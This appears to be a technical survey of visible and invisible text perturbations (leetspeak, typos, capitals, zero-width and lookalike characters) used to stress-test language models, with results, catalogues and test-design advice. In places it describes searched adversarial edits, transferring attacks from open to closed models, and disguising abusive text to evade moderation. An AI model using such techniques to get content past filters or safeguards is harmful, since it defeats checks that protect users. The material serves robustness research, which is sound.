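# Visible and invisible text perturbations against language models: the kinds, the damage to reasoning and the chance of being noticed

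## What a text perturbation is and how a language model reads it

A text perturbation is a change to the spelling, layout or encoding of a text that should leave its task and correct answer the same. Typing errors are an everyday example. Others are leetspeak (digits or symbols in place of similar-looking letters, such as 3 for e), random capitals, shuffled words, abbreviations, invisible characters, and lookalike characters, which have a different code from the letters they replace but look the same or nearly the same. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, may answer a question correctly but get it wrong once the text is perturbed.

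People mistype, so developers want to know how much accuracy a model loses on careless input. Some people also change text on purpose, for instance to get an abusive message past an automatic moderator. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, put the same weakness to a defensive use: they hid invisible characters in exam questions so that a chatbot would do badly on a pasted copy. The term adversarial perturbation covers changes that someone makes or chooses in order to cause a failure. It is narrower than "adversarial example", which, as TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* explains, also takes in inputs that an attacker writes from scratch. (NLP is natural language processing.)

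### A function from text to text

A perturbation is a function $g$ that takes a text $x$ and some settings $s$ and returns a changed text, $x^{*} = g(x; s)$. The settings specify the kind of edit, the perturbation rate (the share of words or characters that change), the parts of the prompt that must not change and, if the edit involves randomness, the random seed.

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple perturbation called keyboard noise. A function selects a share of the words and, in each, replaces one randomly chosen character with its neighbour on the keyboard. Given the question "Which option best explains why the ice melted faster on the metal surface?", it might change "explains" to "expkains" and leave the other words unchanged. That alters one word in thirteen, or about 8%. Zhu and colleagues tested rates of 5, 10, 20 and 30%.

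*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) describes a similarly named typo function, also based on neighbouring keys, but this one sometimes doubles a letter instead. Its rate is a probability applied to tokens (the pieces of text a model receives) rather than a share of words, so anyone repeating a test should note that a setting of 0.1 means something different in the two papers. In maths and multiple-choice questions, the function changes only the problem text, not the instructions about answer format. In programming tasks, it changes only the docstring (the plain-language description inside the code), because a typo in the code itself could break the program, and the test would then no longer be about altered instructions.

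Research on adversarial perturbations developed around images, where "small" has a clear meaning because an image is a grid of numbers and each number can change by a tiny amount. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) describes small, deliberately worst-case changes that make a neural network give a wrong answer with high confidence. In a well-known example, a classifier mistakes an altered picture of a panda for a gibbon. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* points out that the change is too small to affect the ordinary 8-bit version of the picture.

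Text can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. The smallest possible change to "cat" is to replace, add, remove or swap whole characters. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) concludes that two different sequences of text are never entirely indistinguishable. Their character codes always differ, but they can look identical on screen. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) lists an attack that uses zero-width characters, lookalikes and similar tricks, which a reader can't detect by looking at the screen. The number of characters changed is therefore a poor guide to how much a reader sees.

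### Tokens and fragmentation

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens from a fixed list and replaces each token with its number, so a language model receives numbers rather than letters. Most tokenizers get their list by starting from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merging the pairs that occur together most often in a large body of text. Common words become single tokens while rare strings stay in pieces, so a single wrong letter can cause a common word to be split into several tokens.

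The word "the" shows what happens. In this table a question mark stands for the token of an invisible character.

| What the text contains | What the screen shows | Tokens | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | the | the | Zhuo and colleagues |
| thr | thr | th, r | illustrative |
| the, with one invisible character after the t | the | t, ?, he | illustrative |
| the, with an invisible character after every letter | the | t, ?, h, ?, e, ? | Zhuo and colleagues |

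The splits shown are plausible examples; each tokenizer has its own list of tokens and may split the word differently. The invisible characters in the last row are variation selectors, Unicode control characters that display nothing themselves but are copied along with the text.

Fragmentation is the splitting of a word into more and rarer tokens than its normal spelling would give. It is different from added length. Zhu and colleagues compared the two using 500 questions from GSM8K, a standard set of school-level maths word problems, which averaged 59 tokens. Keyboard errors in a tenth of the words raised the average to 62 tokens and left 92% of the original tokens intact. Filler words such as "um" raised it to 63 but left 99% intact. Zhu and colleagues attribute most of the harm to the loss of familiar tokens, although Zhuo and colleagues found that larger models lose little when they receive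 clean text one character at a time.

A perturbation can also make the tokenizer merge characters. When Zhuo and colleagues inserted a visible letter A after every character instead of an invisible character, the tokenizer often merged the A with its neighbours into a single token. The resulting tokens had little to do with the original word and disrupted the model more than splitting alone did. When they forced the tokenizer to keep every character separate, the extra damage disappeared. A tester who wants to know why a perturbation does damage should therefore print the tokens, since neither splitting nor merging is visible in the text on the screen.

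### Random changes and searched changes

The typo functions described so far choose the word and letter at random and use no information about the model under test. In a searched perturbation, someone tries many edits against one particular model and keeps whichever does the most harm. The search tries to maximize $L(f(g(x; s)), y)$ over the settings $s$, within some limit on the edits, where $f$ is the model, $y$ is the correct answer and $L$ is a loss that grows as the model's output moves away from $y$.

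Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, built a search of this kind for typos. Their algorithm ranks the words of a question by gradient, which estimates how strongly each word affects the loss and requires access to the model's weights. It then draws a word from the top of the ranking, draws a letter from that word, and applies one of four typos: a neighbouring key, a doubled letter, a missing letter or an extra space. It repeats these draws to get a batch of candidates, runs the model on all of them, and starts again from the best one, once for each edit allowed. The best candidate is the one most likely to make the model reply that it is unable to answer, even though Gan and colleagues then measure how often the model's answers are still correct.

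Searched edits did much more damage than random typos. Mistral-7B, a small open model, solved 43.7% of the original GSM8K problems, 39.2% with random typos and 27.1% after four searched edits. Random typos barely changed Gemma-7B's score (39.9% before, 40.3% after), while the search lowered it to 29.8%. Edits found on Mistral-7B also worked on a larger model, Vicuna-33B, which fell from 38.2% to 26.4%. An attacker who cannot see inside a closed model may therefore be able to search on an open one and reuse the results. All of these models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. But search still has the same advantage over random perturbation, because it gets many tries per question instead of one.

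The open-source Python library TextAttack has an "augment" command, which changes a file of texts at a chosen rate without consulting any model, and an "attack" command, which searches for changes that make a particular model fail. In an example from its documentation, an older type of classifier judged 157 of 200 film reviews correctly. The search then found changes that made it misjudge 128 of those, at an average of about 33 queries each, leaving 29 of the 200 correct (14.5%). A report that the model's accuracy "fell to 14.5% under typos" would be badly misleading if it omitted the search.

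Some perturbations follow fixed rules, with no randomness or search. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) rewrites problems this way and gives the model instructions for decoding them. The logic of each problem stays intact, and the test can be repeated exactly.

Most of the results below come from random perturbations, so they show the average damage to a model at a given perturbation rate. An attacker who can search for the most harmful edits would probably do more damage with the same number.

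### Three observers and four questions

How easy a perturbation is to detect depends on whether a person, a filter or the model is detecting it. A person sees the displayed text, and the model receives tokens. A filter is a program that inspects an input before it reaches the model and flags, cleans or blocks it. It works on character codes, so it can detect a zero-width character as easily as a letter if the programmer included a check for it. In the exam scheme of Zhuo and colleagues, the candidate sees an ordinary question, but the pasted copy contains at least one hidden character after every visible one. A filter could delete all the hidden characters with one short rule.

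It is harder to tell whether the model has detected a perturbation, and the only easy evidence is its written output. With one hidden character after each visible one, Qwen3-30B wrote out a cleaned version of the problem in 67.3% of its responses, though only about a third of those versions were correct. Llama3.1-70B wrote out a cleaned version in 5%. A model can also answer correctly without showing any sign that it detected the change, so the absence of such signs doesn't prove that it missed the change.

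Disagreements over whether a perturbation is noticeable often arise because papers don't specify who or what would notice it. Gan and colleagues call their typos imperceptible and say that conventional spelling and grammar checks don't flag such errors. The older survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) says instead that both people and grammar software spot invalid words easily. The survey is surely right about "juumps", one of Gan and colleagues' own examples, which any spellchecker would underline. Gan and colleagues also left word shuffling, abbreviations, random capitals and leetspeak out of their attack as "usually noticeable and easily corrected". That may well be true for a human reader, but a filter might not catch these changes and a model might not correct them.

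Even with a person as the observer, there are four separate things to ask:

- Can the person still read the text? This is its legibility.
- Does the person see that something has changed?
- Does the person suspect that a computer altered the text?
- Would a careful reader still reach the original correct answer? If so, the perturbation is answer-preserving.

A text can easily pass some of these tests and fail others. *Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Human* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2024) compares two altered versions of a film review. One has "gaced" for "graced", which a reader may well notice and take for a human typo. The other contains only correctly spelled words, but it has "usa childish comedies" where the original had "american teen comedies", which looks much more like the work of a machine. An example from Roth and colleagues passes the first three tests and fails the last.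 Changing "100°F" to "102°F" leaves a sentence that reads well and raises no suspicion but states a different fact. In a maths problem, an edit like that changes the solution, so a tester who keeps the old answer key will mark a correct response as wrong. I would be suspicious of any accuracy figure from a test whose perturbations could change digits.

### The four constraints of Morris and colleagues

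The usual vocabulary for text attacks comes from Morris and colleagues. In their definition, an attack starts from an input that the model handles correctly. It succeeds if the changed version achieves the attacker's goal and satisfies a set of constraints, each a yes-or-no test on the original and changed texts. They name four kinds of constraint and illustrate violations of them with altered versions of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

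"A winter's day" does not preserve *meaning* (they call it semantics). Preserving meaning normally preserves the correct answer, but they give an exception. If the task is to tell modern from early modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the answer.

A perturbation may be required to keep the text grammatical, a constraint that "Shall I compares thee" breaks. Someone trying to get a plagiarised essay past a checker would care about this constraint, but someone sending typos has already given it up.

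A constraint on *overlap with the original* limits how far the characters may differ. The difference is often measured by edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. A line containing both "Conpp$haaare" and "5umm3r's" breaks this limit.

*Non-suspicion* means that the changed text must look unmodified. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning but sounds wrong for Shakespeare. This constraint depends on context, since a sentence that looks normal in a young child's homework may look odd in an academic paper. Morris and colleagues test it by asking judges to sort real texts from computer-altered ones.

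The scheme comes from work on classifiers and synonym swaps, and it fits character-level changes less well, especially in how it measures overlap. Adding a hidden character after every visible one gives an edit distance equal to the full length of the text, which is close to the worst possible score, yet the text looks the same on screen. A single leetspeak digit has an edit distance of only 1 but is plainly visible. The scheme also has no constraint for legibility or for whether readers notice the change, so a tester has to measure these separately.

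### When a human reader matters

Morris and colleagues say that which constraints apply depends on the attacker's situation. A fake review has to get past a filter and then persuade customers, and a phishing email has to get past a spam filter and then fool its recipient. In both cases, a text that looks tampered with has failed even if it got past the filter. Tonni and colleagues use these two examples to argue for studying suspicion.

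In some attacks the text must stay legible, but it does not matter whether the reader notices that it was altered. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argue that someone trying to get abuse past a moderation system needs only to evade the system and keep the insult readable, so requiring the change to be hidden is an unnecessary restriction. Morris and colleagues make a similar point about illegally shared PDFs, whose readers know that someone has altered the file and want it anyway.

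Often no person reads the input. A program may collect web pages or customer messages and pass them straight to a model. Leetspeak is then no more likely to be detected than a zero-width character, unless a filter checks for one and not the other. Of the four questions, only the last still matters to a tester, who can't say the model got the answer wrong unless the correct answer is unchanged.

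## Sorting a perturbation by what it changes and whether it shows

The name of a perturbation often leaves open what happens to the text. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, points out that two studies reporting results for "typos" may have made different edits, since each research team writes its own code. Five questions, taken in this order, describe a perturbation well enough to compare it with someone else's:

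1. Which unit changes? If the letters on the screen stay the same and only their codes differ, the unit is the code. If letters or spaces change, it is the character. If whole words appear, disappear, move or give way to others, it is the word. A paraphrase changes the sentence.
2. Which operation does it use: replacing, inserting, deleting, reordering or changing case? Splitting a word inserts a space, and merging two words deletes one.
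3. Does it show on the screen? Put the original and the changed text side by side in the program where people will read them. If someone can point to a difference, the change is visible. Whether a reader without the original would notice it is a separate matter.
4. Is it answer-preserving?
5. Can a fixed rule undo it? A fixed rule is a short program that restores the text without guessing.

Questions 1 and 2 can be answered from the code that makes the change. Question 3 requires viewing the text on a screen, and question 4 requires a careful reader. If the answer to question 5 is yes, a few lines of normalisation code run before the model would remove the problem, and a test that omits them may overstate the danger to a real system.

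The table applies the questions to eleven common perturbations of English text.

| Perturbation | Example | Unit | Operation | Shows? | Answer-preserving? | Fixed rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leetspeak | h3at | character | replace | yes | usually, but "s + 4" can become "5 + 4" | partly, since a 3 may be a real digit |
| Random capitals | hEaT | character | change case | yes | usually, but mW and MW are different units | mostly, though lower case turns "US" into "us" |
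| Typos | hest, haet | character | replace, insert, delete or reorder | yes | usually, but "form" can become "from" | no, a spellchecker has to guess |
| Spacing changes | he at, themetal | character | insert or delete | yes, but a doubled space barely | usually, but "2 5" is not 25 | for extra spaces between words only |
| Word shuffling | metal the on ice | word | reorder | yes | often not | no |
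| Abbreviation insertion | temp for temperature | word | replace | yes | usually, but "min" may mean minute or minimum | partly, with a word list |
| Filler words | the, um, ice | word | insert | yes | usually, but "like 12" may mean about 12 | partly, since "like" is also an ordinary word |
| Synonym replacement | swift for quick | word | replace | yes, beside the original | often, if the synonym fits the context | no |
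| Lookalike characters | Cyrillic а for Latin a | code | replace | no, or barely | yes | mostly, with a table of lookalikes |
| Zero-width characters | a hidden character inside "heat" | code | insert | no | yes | yes, by deleting them |
| Text-direction controls | a code that makes text run right to left | code | insert, sometimes also reorder | depends on use and software | yes, if the display looks normal | depends on use |

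Text-direction controls don't fit a single category because people use them in two opposite ways. Tran's version wraps ordinary text in a control code, so that many programs display it backwards. The invisible attack in the survey by Roth and colleagues can store the letters out of order and use control codes to display them correctly. Deleting the codes repairs Tran's text but leaves the other text scrambled.

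Researchers often assume that a perturbation leaves the correct answer unchanged. Tran is unusual in testing a similar assumption, that the meaning stays the same. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, compared 313 pairs of original and changed texts. It found the same meaning in every pair that differed only in layout, in conventions such as date formats, or in extra characters at the start and end, and in 74% of pairs with word-level changes. Character changes such as leetspeak and lookalikes scored low, which Tran says is "by design" because a human reader still recovers the meaning. But a low score may only show that the model could not read the text, which is the weakness these perturbations are meant to test. The pairs also came from only six input texts. A person should check at least a sample of the changed texts before anyone relies on the original answer key.

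### Four catalogues and how they sort

Roth and colleagues sort the components of attacks: the operation, the source of the replacement, the search method and the constraints. Earlier surveys grouped whole attacks by features such as the size of the unit and the attacker's goal, but they object that many attacks differ in only one component. In their title, "token" means any piece of a document, from a character to a phrase, not the output of a tokenizer.

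They focus mostly on replacement, the most popular operation. The replacement may be any character, an imitation of a human mistake, a similar-looking character, or a synonym from a list. It may also come from a language model's guess at the missing word or from word embeddings, which place words that occur in similar contexts close together. Embeddings are a risky source for a reasoning test, because "east" and "west" occur in similar contexts and swapping them can change the answer.

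Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, restrict their catalogue to changes of characters, which they call low-level attacks. They argue that a spammer or an abusive commenter would misspell a word or put symbols inside it, while choosing the most damaging synonym takes knowledge of the model or unlimited access to its predictions. The abstract counts nine attacks, but the catalogue itself has ten:

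- shuffling the inner letters of a word, or all of them
- inserting punctuation or spaces inside words
- removing the vowels
- cutting off the last letter
- joining words
- keyboard typos
- real misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history
- spellings that sound the same
- similar-looking characters

Eger and Benz chose attacks that leave text readable to people, relying on earlier research on reading for most of them. They acknowledge one exception, shuffling all letters, which they included "for completeness" without expecting people to cope well with it.

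Eger and Benz tested the attacks on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, in three classification tasks. Inserted punctuation and similar-looking characters did the most damage. Sound-alike spellings did the least and never lowered performance by more than about 10 percentage points, though many of these replacements left the word unchanged. The scores are now dated, but one experiment suggests a way to sort the attacks. Eger and Benz trained RoBERTa on one attack and tested it on another, in a task that labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. Training on most of the attacks that replace, insert or remove characters helped against others of that type. The two kinds of shuffling formed a separate group, and sound-alike spellings formed another. By this criterion, similar-looking characters belong with typos, although a reader could easily tell the two apart.

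Moffett and Dhingra (2025), in *Close or Cloze?*, sort perturbations by what they leave intact. A phonetic attack keeps the sound of the word ("attaks"), a visual attack keeps its look, and a typo keeps most of its letters. Each class contains three attacks, which come from earlier work or, in one case, are their own design. A reader can recover the word by sounding it out in the first class, matching the shapes of the letters in the second, and working out the typing mistake in the third.

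Tran's perturber is a program that applies one named perturbation per call, with a seed, so that another team can repeat the edit exactly, except for paraphrases and other edits made by a language model. It offers 68 perturbations in 11 families, sorted mainly by the part of the input they change. For ten of the perturbations, it can also check Tran's version against the original code from *Brittlebench* (2026), a benchmark of how sensitive models are to the form of a prompt.

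The character family in perturber mixes visible and invisible changes, including leetspeak, random capitals, lookalike characters, zero-width spaces and text-direction controls. A separate mark, "in scope", identifies natural surface changes that a real user could produce and that keep the meaning. Eight entries fail this test, including some that hide instructions in invisible characters. Tran counts the text-direction control as in scope because the text "still reads the same", but according to the catalogue's own entry, many viewers show the text reversed. A tester who selects perturbations by this mark should first check how each one looks on a screen.

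### The word-recovery test

Moffett and Dhingra tested their classes by giving people and models a perturbed word on its own and asking for the original. Their dataset has 7,911 English words and 325,724 perturbed versions. Without a surrounding sentence, a model can't guess the word from context, so the test isolates the ability to undo the perturbation.

Five people each worked through 500 words. They got 90.2% right even when the word was unchanged, because people make typing mistakes, so their scores are not an upper limit. The published model scores are differences from the human score, which we converted to plain accuracy here.

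| Who or what recovers the word | Phonetic | Typo | Visual |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72.3% | 56.9% | 63.2% |
| GNU Aspell, a spellchecker | 65.8% | 47.2% | 37.9% |
| GPT-4, no examples in the prompt | 69.4% | 66.2% | 74.5% |
| Llama-2-70B, no examples in the prompt | 56.6% | 54.7% | 40.3% |
| ByT5, trained on the same class | 65.9% | 45.4% | 78.9% |
| ByT5, trained on the other two classes | 46.1% | 31.2% | 22.3% |

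GPT-4 beat the human readers on typos and visual attacks. Llama-2-70B, an open model, came close to them on typos but scored 23 points below them on visual attacks. Moffett and Dhingra couldn't rule out that the companies behind the closed models clean the input before the model receives it, which would help most with unusual characters. These models are all several generations old, so the gap between open and closed models may be different today.

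The results for ByT5, a small model that reads bytes instead of tokens, are more useful for sorting. After training on visual attacks, it recovered more of the visually altered words than GPT-4 did, but after training on phonetic attacks and typos, it recovered only 22.3% of the words altered in those ways. Moffett and Dhingra suspect that it had largely memorised which character stands for which letter. Their finding fits poorly with Eger and Benz's training experiment, where typos and visual changes fell into one group. The two experiments used different models and different tasks (recovering a word is harder than labelling it as a noun), so neither grouping can be assumed to hold for a new model without testing.

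Readability also varies widely within classes. Among visual attacks, people recovered 83.0% of words when letters were replaced with variants of themselves, such as accented ones, but 47.2% when an algorithm chose the replacements by comparing pictures of characters. For phonetic attacks, recovery ranged from 50.0% to 86.3%. Both gaps are about 36 points, more than twice the 15-point gap between the easiest and hardest classes. Knowing that an attack is visual therefore doesn't help much in predicting whether people can read the result.

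Surrounding text helped only partly. Moffett and Dhingra perturbed one word in each of 5,000 scientific abstracts and gave Llama-2-13B the whole abstract. The model recovered about 92% of the words it had also recovered when shown them alone, and about half of those it had not.

A trained model can sometimes undo a change that no fixed rule can. When Moffett and Dhingra perturbed half the words in a set of social media comments with visual attacks, Mistral-7B's score for detecting hateful, offensive and toxic comments fell from 0.80 to 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They then had ByT5 rewrite every word containing a character outside the basic English set, and the score rose to 0.77. They had trained ByT5 on the same attacks, so an attacker who used new characters would probably do more damage.

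### Where the catalogues disagree

Almost every catalogue classifies leetspeak differently. Roth and colleagues list it under human errors, next to keyboard typos. Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, call it a visual modification. Tran and *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) both list it with character-level perturbations. *See the Text* (2025) separates character-level attacks from visual ones, although a visual attack also changes characters.

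Of these labels, "character-level" refers to the unit changed, "visual" to what the change preserves, and "human error" to how a reader might excuse it, so leetspeak can be both character-level and visual. "Human error" fits leetspeak least well, since Roth and colleagues define that group as changes that pass for innocent mistakes, and hardly anyone types "h3ll0" by accident. Even "visual" doesn't cover every digit used in place of letters. In "I luv U 2!", which Eger and Benz give as a typical piece of internet slang, the 2 replaces "too" because it sounds the same.

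Other familiar names are no more stable:

- Typos are in Tran's word-level family, although the entry describes them as character-level. Moffett and Dhingra's typo class includes punctuation inserted inside words, which Eger and Benz list separately as a way round censorship.
- "Abbreviations" in perturber means writing abbreviations out, so that "e.g." becomes "for example". Someone who wants to test shortened words needs the reverse operation.
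- Zhu and colleagues insert filler words. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* deletes them, and its list of 508 fillers includes "and" and "to". Deleting "to" from "increase to 20" leaves "increase 20", which a reader could take as an increase of 20.

*NL-Augmenter* (Dhole, Gangal and colleagues, 2021) avoids some of this by giving each of its 117 text-changing functions several tags instead of a single class. For instance, a function that replaces sums of money has the tags "lexical" and "possible-meaning-alteration", among others. The five questions work the same way, because the answer to one does not determine the answer to the next.

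### Visibility is a scale

Visibility comes in degrees, though the table gives yes or no for most perturbations. A zero-width character is normally invisible. A Cyrillic а looks the same as a Latin a in most fonts. The accent on ĉ is small but noticeable on a close look, and the 3 in "h3at" is obvious at a glance.

Eger and colleagues built a program whose changes cover part of this scale. Each character has a chosen probability of being replaced from one of three sets of substitutes: the same letter with an accent or similar mark, characters that Unicode (the standard list of character codes) describes as the same letter, or characters that look most alike when their images are compared pixel by pixel. Six people then tried to write down the original sentences. With accents, they restored 75% of the sentences exactly, no worse than the 72.5% for unchanged text. With the other two sets, errors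 rose steadily as the program replaced more characters, but even at a replacement probability of 80%, people restored at least 93% of all characters.

That seems to conflict with the 47.2% that Moffett and Dhingra report for the same picture-based method. Different units of measurement explain much of the gap. If errors were independent, getting 93% of characters right would mean getting only about 60% of seven-letter words right ($0.93^7 \approx 0.60$). The readers in the earlier study also had whole sentences to help them. Both studies measured legibility, not whether people noticed the change, since the readers knew the text was altered.

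A character's appearance also depends on the font. A capital I and a small l are the same upright stroke in many plain fonts but clearly different in most fonts with serifs. Roth and colleagues give "cl" for "d" as another visual replacement, which works only if the font sets the c and l close together. A method that compares pictures of characters depends on the font used in those pictures, so its "nearest" substitute may stand out on a screen that uses another font. The set based on Unicode descriptions has a different flaw. It includes the Cyrillic и as a substitute for i, though it looks like a reversed N.

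How visible a change is also depends on the software. Some code editors highlight zero-width characters and lookalikes that a web browser does not mark, and a program without the right font may show an empty box in place of a rare letter. A claim that a perturbation is invisible is therefore incomplete unless it names the program and font, and testers should check it in the ones that the intended readers use.

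## Applying the visible changes: leetspeak, capitals, typos, shuffling and abbreviations

A short arithmetic problem shows how each visible change works and where it can go wrong: "Lena has 12 apples and gives 5 to Tom. How many apples does Lena have left?" The answer is 7. The problem has 16 words, counting the two numbers, and 55 letters. The table gives one possible output for each change.

| Change | Result | Is the answer still 7? |
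|---|---|---|
| Leetspeak, all listed letters | L3n4 h45 12 4ppl35 4nd g1v35 5 70 70m. H0w m4ny 4ppl35 d035 L3n4 h4v3 l3f7? | doubtful, since 70 looks like a third number |
| Random capitals, about one letter in ten | LenA has 12 apPles and gives 5 to Tom. HoW many apples dOes Lena have lEft? | yes |
| Keyboard slips in two words | Lena has 12 applws and gives 5 to Tom. How mant apples does Lena have left? | yes |
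| Adjacent letters swapped in two words | Lena has 12 appels and gives 5 to Tom. How mnay apples does Lena have left? | yes |
| Inner letters shuffled in every word | Lnea has 12 aplpes and gvies 5 to Tom. How mnay appels deos Lnea hvae lfet? | yes |
| All words shuffled | apples gives Lena 5 left has How Tom 12 to many does and Lena apples have | nobody can tell |
| Abbreviations from a list | Lena has 12 apples n gives 5 2 Tom. How many apples duz Lena hav left? | doubtful, since "5 2" looks like 52 |

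### Leetspeak

Leetspeak replaces letters using a substitution table, which here turns a, e, i, o, s and t into 4, 3, 1, 0, 5 and 7. This changes 29 of the 55 letters and all 14 words that aren't numbers. Word order, spacing, punctuation, length and the original numbers 12 and 5 stay the same.

A tokenizer with a single token for "apples" has to split "4ppl35" into pieces, perhaps "4", "ppl" and "35". In many tokenizers, that "35" is the same token as the number 35 in an ordinary sentence. The model therefore receives extra numbers as well as damaged words, which is a particular problem in arithmetic.

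Leetspeak can mislead people too. "To Tom" becomes "70 70m", and someone who hasn't seen the original could take 70 for a quantity and 70m for a distance. The word "a" is worse because it becomes the number 4. "Lena buys a melon" turns into "L3n4 buy5 4 m3l0n", which even a careful reader could take to mean four melons.

The tester has to decide which words to exempt. Exempting one- and two-letter words keeps "a" and "to" from becoming numbers but still turns "Tom" into "70m". Exempting three-letter words as well gives "L3n4 has 12 4ppl35 and g1v35 5 to Tom. How m4ny 4ppl35 d035 L3n4 h4v3 l3f7?", where every standalone number comes from the original problem. Some longer words still turn into numbers ("east" becomes 3457), so the program should also skip any word that would become all digits. In this example, the exemptions reduce the words changed from 14 in 16 to 9 in 16, and the tester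 should report the lower figure.

Replacing letters with symbols instead of digits can still make a mathematics problem ambiguous. Some versions of leetspeak write t as a plus sign, which turns "5 to Tom" into "5 +0 +0m".

Dhole and colleagues include a leetspeak function in NL-Augmenter, and in their example "Premier" becomes "Pr33i3r" and "Columbia" becomes "00lu36ia". The digit 3 replaces both e and m, and 0 replaces both C and o, so a program can't reverse the change by looking up each digit. The example also contains real digits, in "33rd" just before "Pr33i3r" and in "2000 to 2001", which becomes "2000 t0 2001".

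The most detailed settings for leetspeak come from an older study of text classifiers. Huertas-García, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2024), in *Camouflage Is All You Need*, used a Python package called pyleetspeak, which picks out the keywords of a text and disguises those instead of random words. They defined three levels of difficulty:

- Level 1 makes simple substitutions, mostly of vowels.
- Level 2 also replaces consonants, borrows letters from other alphabets and inserts punctuation inside words.
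- Level 3 adds more symbols and punctuation, and reverses the order of syllables.

Each level came in two versions, one disguising 15% of the words in a text and the other 65%. In the apple problem, that would be about 2 words in the first version and 10 in the second. Huertas-García and colleagues applied each version to 10, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the texts, which made 30 altered test sets plus the original.

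Huertas-García and colleagues found that disguising text lowered models' performance by at most 14 to 16% in detecting offensive language and 16 to 26% in detecting misinformation, depending on the model's design. When they included disguised text in training, the average drops shrank to 5 to 7% for offensive language and about 2% for misinformation. Neither task involves reasoning, and the models are much older than current ones.

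A higher leetspeak level brings stranger substitutions but not necessarily more of them, because the probability of a change is set to 0.8 at level 1 and 0.5 at levels 2 and 3. Even level 1 includes mathematical symbols, as in "pätiΣnts" and "∀gency". Σ can mean a sum and ∀ means "for all", so a tester who borrows these settings for a maths test should remove such symbols first.

A more recent test covers leetspeak, changed case, swapped words and inserted slang together. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* compares LLaMA-3-8B with five compressed versions that store each parameter in 4 bits. On trivia questions under 15 kinds of change, the compressed versions stayed close to the original model's accuracy. This result may not carry over to reasoning, because recalling a fact from a slightly damaged question is easier than keeping track of quantities in a word problem.

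### Random capitals

Changing capitals doesn't alter the spelling, and a single lowercase command undoes it. It can still make a tokenizer fragment a word, since "apPles" is far rarer than "apples". A tokenizer that lowercases its input first isn't affected, as Dhole and colleagues note about their own function.

Published tests apply capitals in several ways. One function in NL-Augmenter makes each character upper case with a probability of 0.1, and another switches some letters between upper and lower case. Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, pick a word at random and switch the case of either its first letter or all its letters, so "octopus" may become "OCTOPUS". Tran has one function for scattered changes of case, another that capitalises every word and a third that puts the whole text in capitals.

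A rate per character is very different from a rate per word. If each letter has a probability $p$ of becoming a capital, a word with $n$ lower-case letters changes with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

At $p = 0.1$, "apples" has a 47% chance of changing and "to" a 19% chance. In the apple problem, about 4.4 of the 16 words, or 27%, are expected to change. A test that capitalises 10% of letters is therefore much harsher than one that changes 10% of words, although both might be labelled as having a 10% rate.

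Random capitals don't change the meaning of the apple problem, but they can change a problem that uses N for the number of boxes and n for the number of apples in each box, by turning one variable into the other. Converting the text to lower case afterwards makes this worse because it merges the two. Random capitals can also turn Co (cobalt) into CO (carbon monoxide). Testers should exempt variables, units, chemical symbols and program code from the change and from any lower-casing used to repair it.

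Capitals can also cause correct answers to be marked wrong. If the answer is a name from the text, a model may copy it as "LENA", which doesn't match "Lena" when a marking program compares them letter by letter. To prevent this, the NL-Augmenter function that puts a question's background passage in capitals also adds upper-case versions of the correct answers to the key.

Older models were sensitive to case. Moradi and Samwald tested BERT, a language model from 2018, on sorting questions by the type of answer they ask for. Changing the case of one word lowered its score from 90.4 to 78.3. Inserting a stray letter into a word lowered it to 77.4, so changing the case did almost as much harm as a misspelling. ELMo, another model from 2018, reads words character by character, and the change of case lowered its score only from 84.8 to 80.8. This supports the idea that fragmentation caused much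 of the damage to BERT, though the two models also differ in other ways.

### Typos

A typo function usually imitates keyboard slips, swaps adjacent letters, or both. For swaps, Zhu and colleagues select words as they do for keyboard noise and exchange two neighbouring letters in each, so "problem" might become "porblem". Both operations keep the word's length and nearly all its letters, but they can make the tokenizer split it into more pieces.

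Short questions require a rule for rounding the number of words to change. Five per cent of the apple problem is 0.8 of a word. Rounding down leaves the problem unchanged, and rounding up changes one word, or 6% of it. In a collection with many short questions, rounding down would make a model look more robust than it is.

Moradi and Samwald choose a word at random and apply one of several operations. For insertions and deletions, the word must have at least three characters, and the first and last stay in place. Their keyboard slips use an adjacent key. NL-Augmenter's function also uses keys that are farther away. Its example changes "relation" to "relauion" and "indicate" to "indicatx". On a standard English keyboard, u is two keys from t and x is two rows below e, so a typist would rarely make those slips.

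Tran has two versions of the typo change, a plain one with character-level errors and one called "realistic_typos". The second combines keyboard slips, common misspellings, doubled or missing letters, confused vowels, missed spaces, phonetic errors and wrong capitals. It is probably closer to what users type, but a loss of accuracy is harder to explain because so many kinds of error are mixed together.

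Tran's program also resets its random number generator before each call, using seed 0 by default. A tester who keeps the default seed may get errors in similar positions in every question. Deriving a separate seed from each question's number avoids this and still lets another team repeat the test.

Numbers need protection here too. A keyboard slip can turn 5 into 6, and a swap can turn 12 into 21, which would leave Lena with 16 apples. NL-Augmenter describes its swap function as exchanging two adjacent characters and mentions no exemption for digits, so anyone using it on arithmetic should check the code or mask the numbers first.

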